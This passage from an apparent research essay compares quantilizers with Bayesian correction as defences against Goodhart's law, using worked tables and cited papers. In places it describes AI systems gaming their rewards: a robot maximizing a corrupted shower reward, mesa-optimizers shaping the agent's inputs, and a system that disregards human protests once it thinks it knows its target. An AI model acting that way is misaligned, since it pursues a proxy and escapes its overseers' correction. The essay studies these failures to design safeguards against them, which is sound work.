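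When all four premises hold, the loss from randomizing can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, equally likely under γ, and the true values and the noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The left column of the table gives each rule's expected true value in this case, and the right column gives it for the earlier example, in which 99% of errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and 1% have a standard deviation of 10.

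| Rule | Equal normal noise | 1% of errors are wide |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian maximizer | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Take the highest score | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| 1% quantilizer | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Copy γ | 0 | 0 |

When all the scores are equally noisy, the quantilizers do worse than even an agent that doesn't correct its scores, because the correction leaves the ranking unchanged. A fixed *q* also gives up more expected value as the number of actions grows. With a million actions, the Bayesian maximizer's expected value would be 3.4, while the 1% quantilizer's would still be 1.9.

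When 1% of the errors are wide, both quantilizers do far better than the agent that takes the highest score. The top ten scores usually include about four with wide errors, so a random draw from the ten has a good chance of missing them. The Bayesian maximizer does better still, because it recognizes a score of 15 as a sign of a wide error.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Worse Than Random*, holds that this is true in general. Adding randomness can improve an algorithm only if some step of it was doing worse than random. His example is a combination lock with 160,000 possible combinations and an algorithm that enters 0-0-0-0 over and over. Entering random combinations would be better, taking 160,000 tries on average, but trying each combination once, in order, would take only about 80,000. According to a later summary of the post, someone who can recognize that a system is doing worse than random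 ought to be able to improve it without randomness.

### A game with four actions

The quantilizer's advantage appears when an opponent chooses the errors. Suppose γ gives equal probability to four actions with proxy scores of 10, 9, 8 and 0. The opponent can divide a total loss of 4 among the actions, for an average loss of 1 under γ. It knows the agent's rule but not the result of any random draw.

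| Rule | Average score | Worst expected cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first action | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Draw from the first two | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Draw from the first three | 9 | 1.33 | 7.67 |
| Copy γ | 6.75 | 1 | 5.75 |

Drawing from the first three actions is a 75% quantilizer. Taylor's result on average errors implies that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee, and in this game the 75% quantilizer does.

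The opponent can also randomize. Suppose it puts the whole cost on a single action, choosing the first with probability *p*₁, the second with *p*₂ and the third with *p*₃. The agent's expected values for these actions are then 10 − 4*p*₁, 9 − 4*p*₂ and 8 − 4*p*₃. To minimize the agent's best expected value, the opponent makes all three equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the three values add up to 27 − 4 = 23, so each is about 7.67. The probabilities are therefore 7/12, 4/12 and 1/12.

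Statisticians call this the least favorable prior. No rule has an expected value above 7.67 against it, and drawing from the first three actions guarantees that value whatever the opponent does, so neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

Suppose a Bayesian's actual belief about the cost is the least favorable prior. The first three actions then all have a posterior mean of 7.67, so it may pick any of them. If it always picks the first, its guarantee falls to 6. It could break the tie with the quantilizer's random draw, but its beliefs give it no reason to, so the guarantee depends on a choice about which the Bayesian is indifferent.

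A Bayesian with no reason to suspect an opponent might instead spread the expected cost evenly across the four actions. The actions are then worth 9, 8, 7 and −1, so the Bayesian takes the first and expects 9. Under the same beliefs, the quantilizer expects only 8. If chance does place the cost, the quantilizer will get about 100 less than the Bayesian over a hundred such decisions, because there is no opponent to guard against. If an opponent puts the cost on the first action every time, the Bayesian will get 600 and the quantilizer about 767.

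### Errors that respond to the rule

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski argues that overcoming adversarial Goodhart seems to require mixed strategies, which choose at random with fixed probabilities. The averaging argument assumes that errors do not respond to the choice rule, so an action has the same expected value under every rule. That assumption fails against an opponent who studies the rule. The first action in the game is worth only 6 to an agent that always takes it. If the agent draws from three actions instead, the opponent has no single best target, and any action the opponent targets is one the agent takes only a third of the time.

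The combination lock is another example. If the person who set the lock knew the order in which the agent would try the combinations, he would choose the last one, and the search would take 160,000 tries. If the agent shuffles the combinations first, the average returns to about 80,000 tries whichever combination he chooses, much as shuffling a list protects Quicksort.

A Bayesian can allow for an opponent by comparing rules instead of actions. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *p* that an opponent has studied its rule and placed the cost to do the most harm. Otherwise the cost falls on one of the four actions at random. The expected values are:

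| Rule | General formula | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first action | 9 − 3*p* | 9 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Draw from the first two | 8.5 − *p* | 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Draw from the first three | 8 − *p*/3 | 8 | 7.83 | 7.67 |

The agent should take the first action if *p* is below 25%, toss a coin between the first two if *p* is between 25% and 75%, and draw from the first three if *p* is above 75%. Here quantilization follows from a Bayesian calculation, and the right *q* depends on how strongly the agent suspects an opponent. Demski accepts that this reasoning is more or less Bayesian, but he objects that the simple advice to maximize the posterior mean leaves it out.

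Randomizing can even make the errors smaller. Suppose a department head's honest forecast would rank fourth, but he can move it to first by inflating it. He expects to be found out later and to suffer a penalty equal to 40% of the funding's value to him. If the manager always funds the highest forecast and the other heads are honest, he gains by inflating his. If she picks at random from the top three, inflating gives him only a one-in-three chance of funding, so he is better off being honest. Correcting past forecasts with Bayes' rule wouldn't have this effect, and an error model fitted to those forecasts could stop working once the heads learned how she used it. One commenter on Demski's post suggests that combining several metrics can also help, though in a different way.

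How often errors depend on the agent's selection rule is debatable. In a single round of best-of-N sampling, a fixed reward model gives each answer the same score regardless of which rule is then used to choose among them. The errors may be large, but they are fixed before the agent chooses its rule, so an error model can account for them.

Demski replies that an opponent could arise inside the agent, because its own search may turn up mesa-optimizers, which are hypotheses or plans that are themselves optimizers with their own goals. If a mesa-optimizer could predict how the agent would choose, it could shape what the agent sees to serve its own goals. He adds that an agent might need game-theoretic reasoning about this possibility even if no mesa-optimizer ever appears.

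### Guarantees and averages

The case for quantilization doesn't require a real adversary. Demski describes the adversary as a convenient way of stating a robustness property, one that must hold for every possibility in some set. A designer who wants the agent to do well wherever the cost lies is solving the same problem as one who expects an opponent to place it. On this view, a designer may accept a lower expected value for a better worst case, which contradicts the premise that expected true value is the right standard.

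Defenders of expected value can reply that V already accounts for how bad disasters are. If a catastrophe is worth −1,000, a 1% chance of it lowers an action's expected value by about 10, and the agent will avoid the action unless its benefits outweigh that loss. An agent that gives up further value for safety is then more cautious than its own standard requires.

A second reply is that the quantilizer's guarantee of 7.67 is itself an average over the agent's own random draw. If the cost lies on the third action and the agent happens to draw it, the agent gets 4, whereas an agent that takes the first action never gets less than 6. A designer who feared a single terrible outcome would therefore prefer the first action in this game, despite the quantilizer's better average. It is also unclear why an agent that has drawn the third action, and has learned nothing new about the costs, shouldn't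 draw again. Zollman (2019), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, reviews justifications for random choice and concludes that it is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences.

The best defense of the quantilizer is that the agent knows the odds of its own draw exactly, because it set them, but may have no comparable basis for the odds that the cost lies on one action and not another. This is a reason to average over the draw but take the worst case over the costs. Doing so also gives a guarantee that people with different priors can accept, which matters if the designer has to persuade a regulator or the public. This defense works only to the extent that the error model is in doubt. If everyone agreed that the cost was equally likely to lie on any of the four actions, they would also agree that the quantilizer was giving up 1 for nothing.

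An agent can be made cautious without making it choose at random. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) builds caution into a Bayesian agent's beliefs. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive a very bad reward of −L. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids new schemes that might plausibly lead to −L. Suppose L is 1,000, a familiar plan yields 0.9, and a new plan seems to yield 1. The agent will keep to the familiar plan if it thinks the new one has even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of leading to −L. When the value the agent predicts falls below a fixed threshold, it hands control to a safe mentor.

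Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent needs its mentors' guidance for exploration less and less often, and that its average shortfall compared with its best mentor goes to zero. They also prove that if a simple enough computable test can detect an event, the agent's optimizing policy never triggers it before a mentor has. Like a quantilizer's, this protection comes from staying close to conduct that people trust, but it works through a pessimistic prior and a deferral rule. The designers choose this prior for its effects and don't themselves believe that rewards of −L occur. So although the agent reasons by Bayes' rule, it is a poor fit for the premise that the agent's distribution deserves trust.

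Demski mentions another alternative to expected value, for an agent that is unsure which of several value functions is correct. The agent could raise a plan's value under each function to the power of that function's probability, then multiply the results. Suppose plan A is worth 10 under a value function with a probability of 60% and 0 under another with a probability of 40%, while plan B is worth 5 under both. The expected values are 6 and 5, so an ordinary Bayesian picks A. The weighted products are 0 and 5, so this agent picks B, without randomizing. Demski expects the product rule to have problems too, and offers it only to show that an agent need not sacrifice one plausible value function to satisfy the others.

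### Every rule is best for some problem

Taylor proved that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee when the designer knows only γ's average error. Similar results hold for nearly all cautious rules, so this one doesn't give quantilization a special standing among them.

A regularizer is a penalty that an algorithm subtracts from the expected score, such as the KL penalty used in training language models. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that when the whole objective is concave, maximizing it is equivalent to playing against an adversary who changes the rewards and is penalized for doing so. The regularizer determines the adversary's penalty. The resulting policy is also an ordinary optimal policy for the worst-case rewards the adversary picks.

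Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which errors an agent protects itself against when it uses the KL penalty. For a single choice, the agent maximizes E<sub>P</sub>[U] − KL/β, where β sets how weak the penalty is. The best rule draws each action with probability proportional to γ(*a*)e<sup>βU(*a*)</sup>. The penalized score is a guaranteed minimum for the expected true value if the errors satisfy

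E<sub>γ</sub>[e<sup>βX</sup>] ≤ 1.

The adversary's worst choice within this limit makes all the actions equally good. Game theorists call this indifference, and the least favorable prior has the same effect on the first three actions in the game. (The fourth action is so bad that the quantilizer never takes it, and the opponent doesn't need to spend any cost on it.)

The following table compares guarantees for the four actions under each assumption about the errors, with β = 0.4:

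| Rule | Non-negative costs adding up to 4 | E<sub>γ</sub>[e<sup>0.4X</sup>] ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first action | 6.00 | 6.53 |
| Draw from the first three | 7.67 | 8.28 |
| Draw in proportion to γe<sup>0.4U</sup> | 7.31 | 8.43 |
| Copy γ | 5.75 | 6.75 |

The quantilizer has the best guarantee in one column, and the exponential rule has the best in the other. A designer choosing between them has to know which limit better describes the proxy's errors.

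The two limits differ most for rare actions. If the average cost under γ is at most 0.01, an action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under γ could be overrated by up to 100, and one with a probability of 1 in a million by up to 10,000. Under the exponential limit with β = 0.4, those bounds fall to about 23 and 35. The KL penalty is therefore a reasonable safeguard if unusual actions can be only moderately worse than they look. If one of them could be disastrous, the designer needs the quantilizer's limit on how often the agent takes it.

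A designer might instead know how well U and V correlate under γ. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the maximin policy over all true values that have a given correlation *r* with the proxy. Scale U to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under γ, and measure true values in units of their own standard deviation. Then a rule P improves on γ by at least

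*r*E<sub>P</sub>[U] − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − E<sub>P</sub>[U]²),

where χ² = E<sub>γ</sub>[(P/γ)²] − 1 measures how far P departs from γ. For a *q*-quantilizer, χ² is 1/*q* − 1.

Suppose *r* is 0.9 and the scores are normally distributed. A 20% quantilizer will improve on γ by at least 0.64 standard deviations on average, but a 1% quantilizer could do 1.8 standard deviations worse than γ. If U and V were jointly normal with the same correlation, the 1% quantilizer would instead improve on γ by 2.4 standard deviations. Predicting whether it will gain or lose therefore requires a fuller error model than the correlation alone.

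For a single choice, a quantilizer isn't the best rule under this assumption either. The best rule gives no probability to actions below a cutoff, and above it multiplies γ(*a*) by a factor that increases linearly with the score. A quantilizer uses the same factor for every action above its cutoff, while a KL penalty makes the factor increase exponentially. Liu and colleagues tested their approach in five simulated environments against an earlier method that penalizes departures from a reference policy. Their policies did better in the worst case, and over a wide range of correlations they also had higher average rewards that varied less. These results support using maximin methods in practice, though the tests compared them with another cautious method and not with a Bayesian maximizer.

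Bayesian optimality does just as little to justify a choice, because it depends on the prior. In the four-action game, the first action is best if the cost is equally likely to fall on any action, the second is best if the cost certainly falls on the first action, and the third is best if the cost falls on the first action with 60% probability and on the second with 40%. A Bayesian can therefore defend any of the three by choosing a suitable prior, just as a maximin agent can defend many different random rules by choosing a suitable set of errors. Either defense is only as strong as the evidence that the proxy's real errors resemble the assumed ones.

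## When the error model cannot be trusted

A Bayesian maximizer with a wrong error model calculates wrong posterior means and picks the action with the highest posterior mean. It therefore tends to pick an action whose value the model overestimates, just as an agent without an error model tends to pick an action whose value the proxy overestimates.

### How maximizing finds the model's mistakes

Let V̂(*a*) be the posterior mean that the agent calculates for action *a*, and let M(*a*) be the posterior mean it would get from the correct error model. Let *s* be the action with the highest V̂ and *b* the action with the highest M. Then

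V̂(*s*) − M(*s*) ≥ V̂(*b*) − M(*b*),

because V̂(*s*) is at least as large as V̂(*b*), and M(*s*) is no larger than M(*b*). This is the inequality behind the optimizer's curse, with V̂ in place of the proxy and M in place of the true value. Whatever the model's mistakes are, it overrates the chosen action at least as much as it overrates the best one.

A few large errors in the scores are enough to ruin the choice. Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions, whose true values have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of 990 actions have normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other ten scores rely on a faulty data source, and their noise has a standard deviation of 5. By the shrinkage formula, an ordinary action is worth 0.8 times its score on average, and a noisy one only about 0.04 times its score.

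An agent that believes all the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 multiplies every score by 0.8. The top score averages about 8, and more than nine times in ten it belongs to a noisy action. The agent forecasts about 6 and gets about 0.5. The table compares its expected true value with that of other agents, and repeats the comparison with 100 noisy actions instead of ten:

| Rule | 10 noisy actions | 100 noisy actions |
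|---|---|---|
| Bayesian who knows which actions are noisy | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Bayesian who knows only how many are noisy | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Bayesian who thinks none are noisy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% quantilizer | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1.5 | 1.2 |

With ten noisy actions, about three score in the top ten, so the 1% quantilizer usually draws an ordinary action. It does much better than the misinformed Bayesian, even though it uses no information about the noise. With 100 noisy actions, all of the top ten are noisy, and the quantilizer does slightly worse than the misinformed Bayesian. A larger *q* would help, but to know that, the designer would need some idea of how common the noisy actions are.

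Taylor's guarantee doesn't help in either case. With ten noisy actions, the average overestimate under the base distribution is about 0.2, so a 1% quantilizer could lose up to about 20. The quantilizer does well here because the noisy actions are rare and their errors are as often negative as positive. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a related result from a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu. If the reliability of assessments varies enough between options, an agent that picks the top-rated one can predictably choose wrongly.

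### Demski's case and Armstrong's replies

Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* is partly a reply to Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, who had argued that an agent that properly accounts for all its uncertainty about human values no longer has a Goodhart problem. Such an agent maximizes the probability-weighted average of many possible value functions. Demski objects that if each of these functions is somewhat wrong, their average will be somewhat wrong too. The average may be closer to the truth, and so withstand harder optimization before it fails, but he sees this as a difference of degree.

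An example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how much value can be lost by optimizing a proxy. The true value is *x* + *y*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty. Neither can be negative, and resources limit 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> to at most 20. The best outcome has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximizes happiness alone produces 4.25 of it and no beauty. Neth discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that covers such cases: if every feature of the world uses up resources, maximizing a proxy drives each feature it omits to its lowest possible level.

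Now suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *w* that beauty matters as much as happiness, and otherwise that it doesn't matter at all. It then maximizes *x* + *wy*:

| Probability that beauty matters (*w*) | 0 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.18 | 4.00 | 3.74 | 3.32 |
| Beauty | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 2.00 | 2.74 | 3.32 |
| True value | 4.25 | 4.25 | 5.05 | 6.00 | 6.47 | 6.64 |

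An agent that gives the truth a probability of only 25% recovers most of the loss, but one that gives it 5% recovers nothing. The recovery depends on diminishing returns. Each extra unit of happiness takes twice as much to produce as the one before, so the first units of beauty take little by comparison.

In other cases the winning plan can be worth nothing by the true value function. Suppose all the candidate functions run from 0 to 1, and some plan is worth 1 by the true function. If the true function has a weight *w* above one half, a plan worth 0 by that function can't win, because its weighted average is at most 1 − *w* and the good plan's is at least *w*. If *w* is below one half, the worthless plan can win by scoring highly on all the other functions. Demski expects plausible candidates to overlap enough to make this worst case unlikely, but he knows of no guarantee.

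Armstrong replied in the comments that the threshold of one half applies only if true value is roughly linear in resources. If losing some key ingredient sharply reduces value, an agent that knows this will usually keep some of every ingredient that might matter, as in Neth's example. Demski agreed that the argument needs some further assumption but was reluctant to make one about resources.

Demski's second argument is that the zero-disappointment proof, which assumes a correct prior, shows only that the agent doesn't *expect* to be disappointed on average. The misinformed agent in the 1,000-action example doesn't expect to be disappointed either. If its model treats the noise level as known, it can get 6 less than it forecast a hundred times in a row and still make the same forecast the next time.

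An agent with a prior over noise levels would learn from those disappointments if the prior gave some weight to the true pattern of noise, a condition called the realizability assumption. Without it, the agent's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it sees. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favor of two thirds, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80, so the odds favor one of the two false hypotheses by about 2<sup>80</sup> to 1. If the tosses continue, the agent will eventually become just as sure of the other one.

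Demski argued that realizability is an unrealistic assumption for any agent that is a small part of the world it models, because the world is much more complicated than any probability distribution the agent can hold. Armstrong accepted that his approach needs realizability, but gave two reasons for thinking it less demanding than it sounds. First, people's preferences about their own preferences are conditional, so the agent doesn't have to foresee every future problem as long as it would recognize each one when it arose. Second, he defines human preferences as the output of a set procedure that turns observations into a value function using stated assumptions, so the correct answer is among the agent's hypotheses by definition if the set of hypotheses is large enough. Demski still expected a method that doesn't assume realizability to be more robust, partly because people "don't really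 have a utility function, not exactly."

He prefers to ask for calibration, meaning that nobody could improve the agent's forecasts by systematically raising or lowering those at a given level. An agent can pursue calibration by comparing its past forecasts with the results, even if the truth is not among its hypotheses. If projects forecast to earn $5 million have earned $3 million on average, it can lower the next such forecast to $3 million. This works well for the regressional form of Goodhart's law but gives little guidance on rare extremes. An agent that searches more widely than before will find actions with higher forecasts than any in its record, and it will have no past results to use in correcting those forecasts.

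### When the target itself is wrong

Armstrong's procedure makes the correct values part of the agent's hypotheses, but only if the procedure itself is right. Yudkowsky considers what happens if it isn't. He distinguishes the true value V from a formal target T, which is what the designers have told the system to treat as valuable. The system doesn't know T exactly and works with an estimate U. Its error then has two parts:

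U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

Learning more about the world shrinks U − T but leaves T − V unchanged. In Yudkowsky's example, the designers define T by reference to human brains, and the definition is wrong from the start. At first the system knows little about brains, so it treats people's protests as evidence about T and avoids actions they object to. Later it scans brains in detail and works out that, under the definition, the best outcome is to give everyone heroin. Protests then give it no new information about T, so they no longer deter it.

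Designers might try to keep the system permanently uncertain. Yudkowsky replies that if no evidence can reduce the uncertainty, people's protests don't count as evidence either. A system uncertain enough to allow for every possible mistake, and risk-averse enough, might never act. Its designers would then be tempted to remove the caution in cases that looked safe, and the system could exploit any case they misjudged.

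This objection matters little when the target is easy to define. A manager who wants profit can define profit, so T − V is close to zero and nearly all of her error is in the forecast. The objection matters when designers have to specify something like human welfare, which they can't define with confidence.

The *AISC team report* describes a similar problem with probabilities. Ideally, an agent would compute the correct posterior means M from a distribution that captures everything it knows. In practice it has only an estimate of that distribution, so its posterior means V̂ are a new proxy, and maximizing them brings back Goodhart's law. The agent could model the errors in its error model, but that model would have errors too. The team hopes that the first level of correction does some good and suspects that further levels add little. An agent that can improve its beliefs by modeling their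 errors must have formed them poorly.

The levels need not matter equally, though. In the example with ten noisy actions, an agent that allows for 1% of the scores being very noisy gets 2.3 instead of 0.5. If it believes the noise in those scores has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5, it still gets about 2.3, because under either belief it skips the highest scores and picks an action that scored a little over 3. An error model can be quite wrong about the size of large errors and still be useful, as long as it doesn't rule them out.

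### Agents with corrupt rewards

Everitt and colleagues proved the strongest formal result against Bayesian correction in the same paper as their bound for quantilizing agents. Both results assume that only a few states report false rewards, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses. The Bayesian agent treats the rewards it sees only as evidence, and uses a prior over possible environments to maximize its expected *true* reward.

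Even so, they prove that for some sets of possible environments the agent's worst-case shortfall is almost as large as it could be. If *n* states might be corrupt, its long-run average reward can fall short of the best possible by 1 − 1/*n*, where rewards run from 0 to 1. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that its prior favors, given the rewards it has seen. The set contains another environment with the same visible rewards, only two of them false, in which that state is one of the worst and a state that looked bad is the best. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it makes the same choice in both.

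With 1,000 states, two of them corrupt, the Bayesian agent's shortfall can be 0.999, while the quantilizing agent's is at most about 0.09. Both figures are worst cases, so a Bayesian agent may still do better on average if its prior correctly treats the bad environment as very unlikely. But the agent cannot tell from what it sees whether its prior is right about this.

Everitt and colleagues also ran experiments on a grid of 25 squares. One square paid a visible reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one, two or four others were truly worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximizes visible reward, and for two quantilizing agents, which choose at random among sources of visible reward above a threshold:

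| Good squares | Q-learning | Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The quantilizing agents' results varied widely between runs. The threshold of 0.8 recommended by the paper's theorem did badly with a single good square, a case that violates the theorem's assumption that high rewards are common. The experiments didn't include an agent that maximizes expected true reward, so they show only that quantilizing can beat maximizing the proxy.

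Quantilizing also fails if there is no limit on which rewards may be false. Every environment then has a counterpart in which a state truly worth *r* is worth 1 − *r*, but the agent observes the same rewards. An agent's true rewards in the two environments add to 1 per step, so an agent that does well in one does badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half the largest possible. In their example, a robot gets a very high reward for standing in the shower because water has short-circuited its sensor. It might suspect the shower reward and bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the cake reward is the false one.

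Everitt and colleagues prove that the Bayesian agent's average shortfall goes to zero if at most *k* states are corrupt and the agent can learn about each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*k* different states. With two corrupt states, five sources are enough, because at least three must be right and a majority vote gives the true reward. Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations carried out in a safe place could meet this condition, and that ordinary reinforcement learning can't, because the agent sees a state's reward only while in that state. They regard learning from people's behavior as a borderline case.

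### Errors that behavior cannot reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people value from what they do. This requires a model of how people's values lead to their actions, which serves as the error model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent can't learn this model from behavior alone.

Suppose a man buys cigarettes every day. He may value smoking, or he may want to quit and keep failing. In principle, he could even hate everything he chooses and always fail to get what he wants. If all these accounts predict the same purchases, then under Bayes' rule their relative probabilities don't change, however long an agent watches him. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an agent that can already predict everything a person would do, so further observation can't help it decide between such accounts.

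Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simpler account. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. If a program describes a person's values and way of planning, a program that reverses both needs only a few more instructions and predicts the same behavior. Some absurd accounts, such as one in which the person values nothing and follows a fixed list of responses, are simpler than the reasonable one. A realistic account is more complex because it has to describe human biases as well as values.

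"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" concludes that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which no observation can supply. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. They can easily rule out the possibility that a man hates everything he chooses, but it is harder to decide whether a smoker values smoking, which an agent acting on his behalf would need to know.

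Even an agent that knows exactly how people plan can't fully recover their values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behavior determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the state. Suppose a woman takes the bus home every evening. An agent could explain this by attaching the reward to being at home or to riding the bus. If the bus starts going somewhere else, the two explanations predict different choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a wrong model can fit behavior perfectly and still mispredict what people do when circumstances change, although some predictions hold under every reward that fits.

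Most methods for inferring rewards from behavior assume that people either choose optimally or make random mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far real behavior can depart from these assumptions before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild departures can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

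The same difficulty affects the reward models that developers train on people's comparisons of two answers. The usual method assumes that the log-odds of preferring one answer equal the difference in quality. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, uses a more general formula:

log-odds = default + attention × difference in quality.

The default covers habits such as favoring longer answers, and attention measures how easily people notice the difference. If people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that few people notice. Xing proves that any set of true qualities can explain the votes, given suitable defaults. More votes can't tell these explanations apart, and neither can a prior over qualities without assumptions about attention and defaults.

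The usual method can go wrong even if most people prefer the better answer in every pair. In a version of Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%, because B's advantage over C is the easiest to see. The fitted scores rank B first, even though A is best. Xing also found cycles in the preferences of voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. No single quality score could produce these cycles, and they were too large to be sampling noise.

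### Signs that an error model is credible

The website Coverage Critic argues that the Bayesian remedy is often unrealistic for charitable funding when the uncertainty is poorly understood, and that precise probabilities can't represent every kind of uncertainty. How far these objections apply depends on the evidence for the error model.

The best evidence for an error model is a record of true values, or good measurements of them, for comparable actions. Meta's repeated experiments provide such a record for its product changes. The next product change will probably resemble earlier ones, so past errors are a fair guide to future ones. Mudd and colleagues also propose monitoring the correction continually once it is in use. A plan unlike anything people have tried has no record of comparable actions, so its error model is mostly assumption.

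The model should also be accurate for the actions the agent selects, which is a harder test than being accurate on average. In the example with ten noisy actions, a random sample of 100 actions has about a 35% chance of including none of them, so the wrong model could look perfect. Measuring the ten highest-scoring actions would be more informative, because the wrong model forecasts an average of about 3.2 for them and their true average is about 1.8.

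*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how often researchers skip this test. It found 55 papers from the past decade in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under decisions that nobody had made. Many defended this by noting that the model was accurate and well calibrated on data not used to train it. But those data came from decisions made the old way, and the new method favors the cases where the model overestimates the outcome.

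To measure the effect, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no method could do better than chance. The standard evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gains for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that these published gains are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the researchers behind one of the assignment algorithms developed estimates that don't rely on a predictive model.

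Such estimates are possible if chance played a part in past decisions. For example, if a lottery assigned refugees to cities, an evaluator can look at the refugees who were sent where the algorithm would have sent them and see how many found work. This method requires no error model, but it uses only a fraction of the data, so the results are imprecise when there are many options. Randomization also gives quantilization an advantage unrelated to worst cases. A quantilizer chooses at random with known probabilities, so its record, unlike a deterministic maximizer's, can be used to evaluate other ways of choosing among the same actions.

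A further sign of credibility is that the choice survives plausible changes to the prior and the noise. Suppose the top two candidates in the 1,000-action example have scores of 8 and 3.3. The table gives their posterior means under three error models:

| Error model | Score of 8 | Score of 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 1% of scores have noise of 5 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
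| 1% of scores have noise of 10 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

The choice depends on whether large errors are possible at all, and the scores are evidence that they are. If all the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of a score as high as 8 among 1,000 actions would be less than one in a billion. That rules out this model, and the action that scored 3.3 is the better choice under both of the others. If the choice had instead varied across reasonable estimates of the noise, the agent would have been relying on a guess.

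This test covers only the models that someone has thought to try. In Neth's example, an agent could consider many value functions that all leave out beauty, and vary their probabilities freely. It would produce no beauty under any of them, so its choice would look robust.

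## Using partial knowledge of the error

A designer often knows something about a proxy's errors but not enough to specify an error model. She may have measured the average error on ordinary actions, know which scores are unreliable, or have a sample of past forecasts with their outcomes. She can use this knowledge to correct the scores or to limit how strongly the agent selects for high scores.

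### Setting *q* from a measured error

Taylor showed how to calculate the best *q* from a limit on the proxy's average error under γ. Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, extended the idea to a proxy that comes with its own estimate of how uncertain it is. From examples that people have rated, the agent learns a probability distribution φ over value functions. For each action *a*, φ(*v* | *a*) is the density that φ gives to a true value of *v*, where true values run from 0 to 1. The choice then takes four steps:

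1. Test φ on actions drawn from γ that it did not learn from. The loss for an action is −ln φ(V(*a*) | *a*), which is high when φ considered the action's true value unlikely. The test gives an upper bound B on the average loss under γ.
2. Work out how large the average loss could be under another rule P. If P makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as γ does, Taylor's first theorem limits the growth of any non-negative cost to a factor of 1/*q*. The loss can be negative, so first add a constant C that makes it non-negative. The average loss under P, plus C, is then at most (B + C)/*q*.
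3. Find the value function that is worst for P among all those within this limit.
4. Choose the rule P whose worst case is best.

The calculation is short if φ is normal for each action, with mean U(*a*) and standard deviation σ(*a*), and if we ignore the limits of 0 and 1. The loss then depends on the true value only through (X/σ)². Suppose the test shows that this quantity averages at most 1 under γ, so that it averages at most 1/*q* under P. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under P is at most √(E<sub>P</sub>[σ²]/*q*), which gives

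guaranteed value = E<sub>P</sub>[U] − √(E<sub>P</sub>[σ²]/*q*).

If γ spreads the scores evenly from 0 to 1 and σ is the same for every action, the best *q* is σ<sup>2/3</sup>, so a more accurate proxy lets the agent sample from a smaller top fraction of actions. The best choice for σ = 0.1 is a 22% quantilizer with a guaranteed value of 0.68, and for σ = 0.01 it is a 5% quantilizer with a guaranteed value of 0.93.

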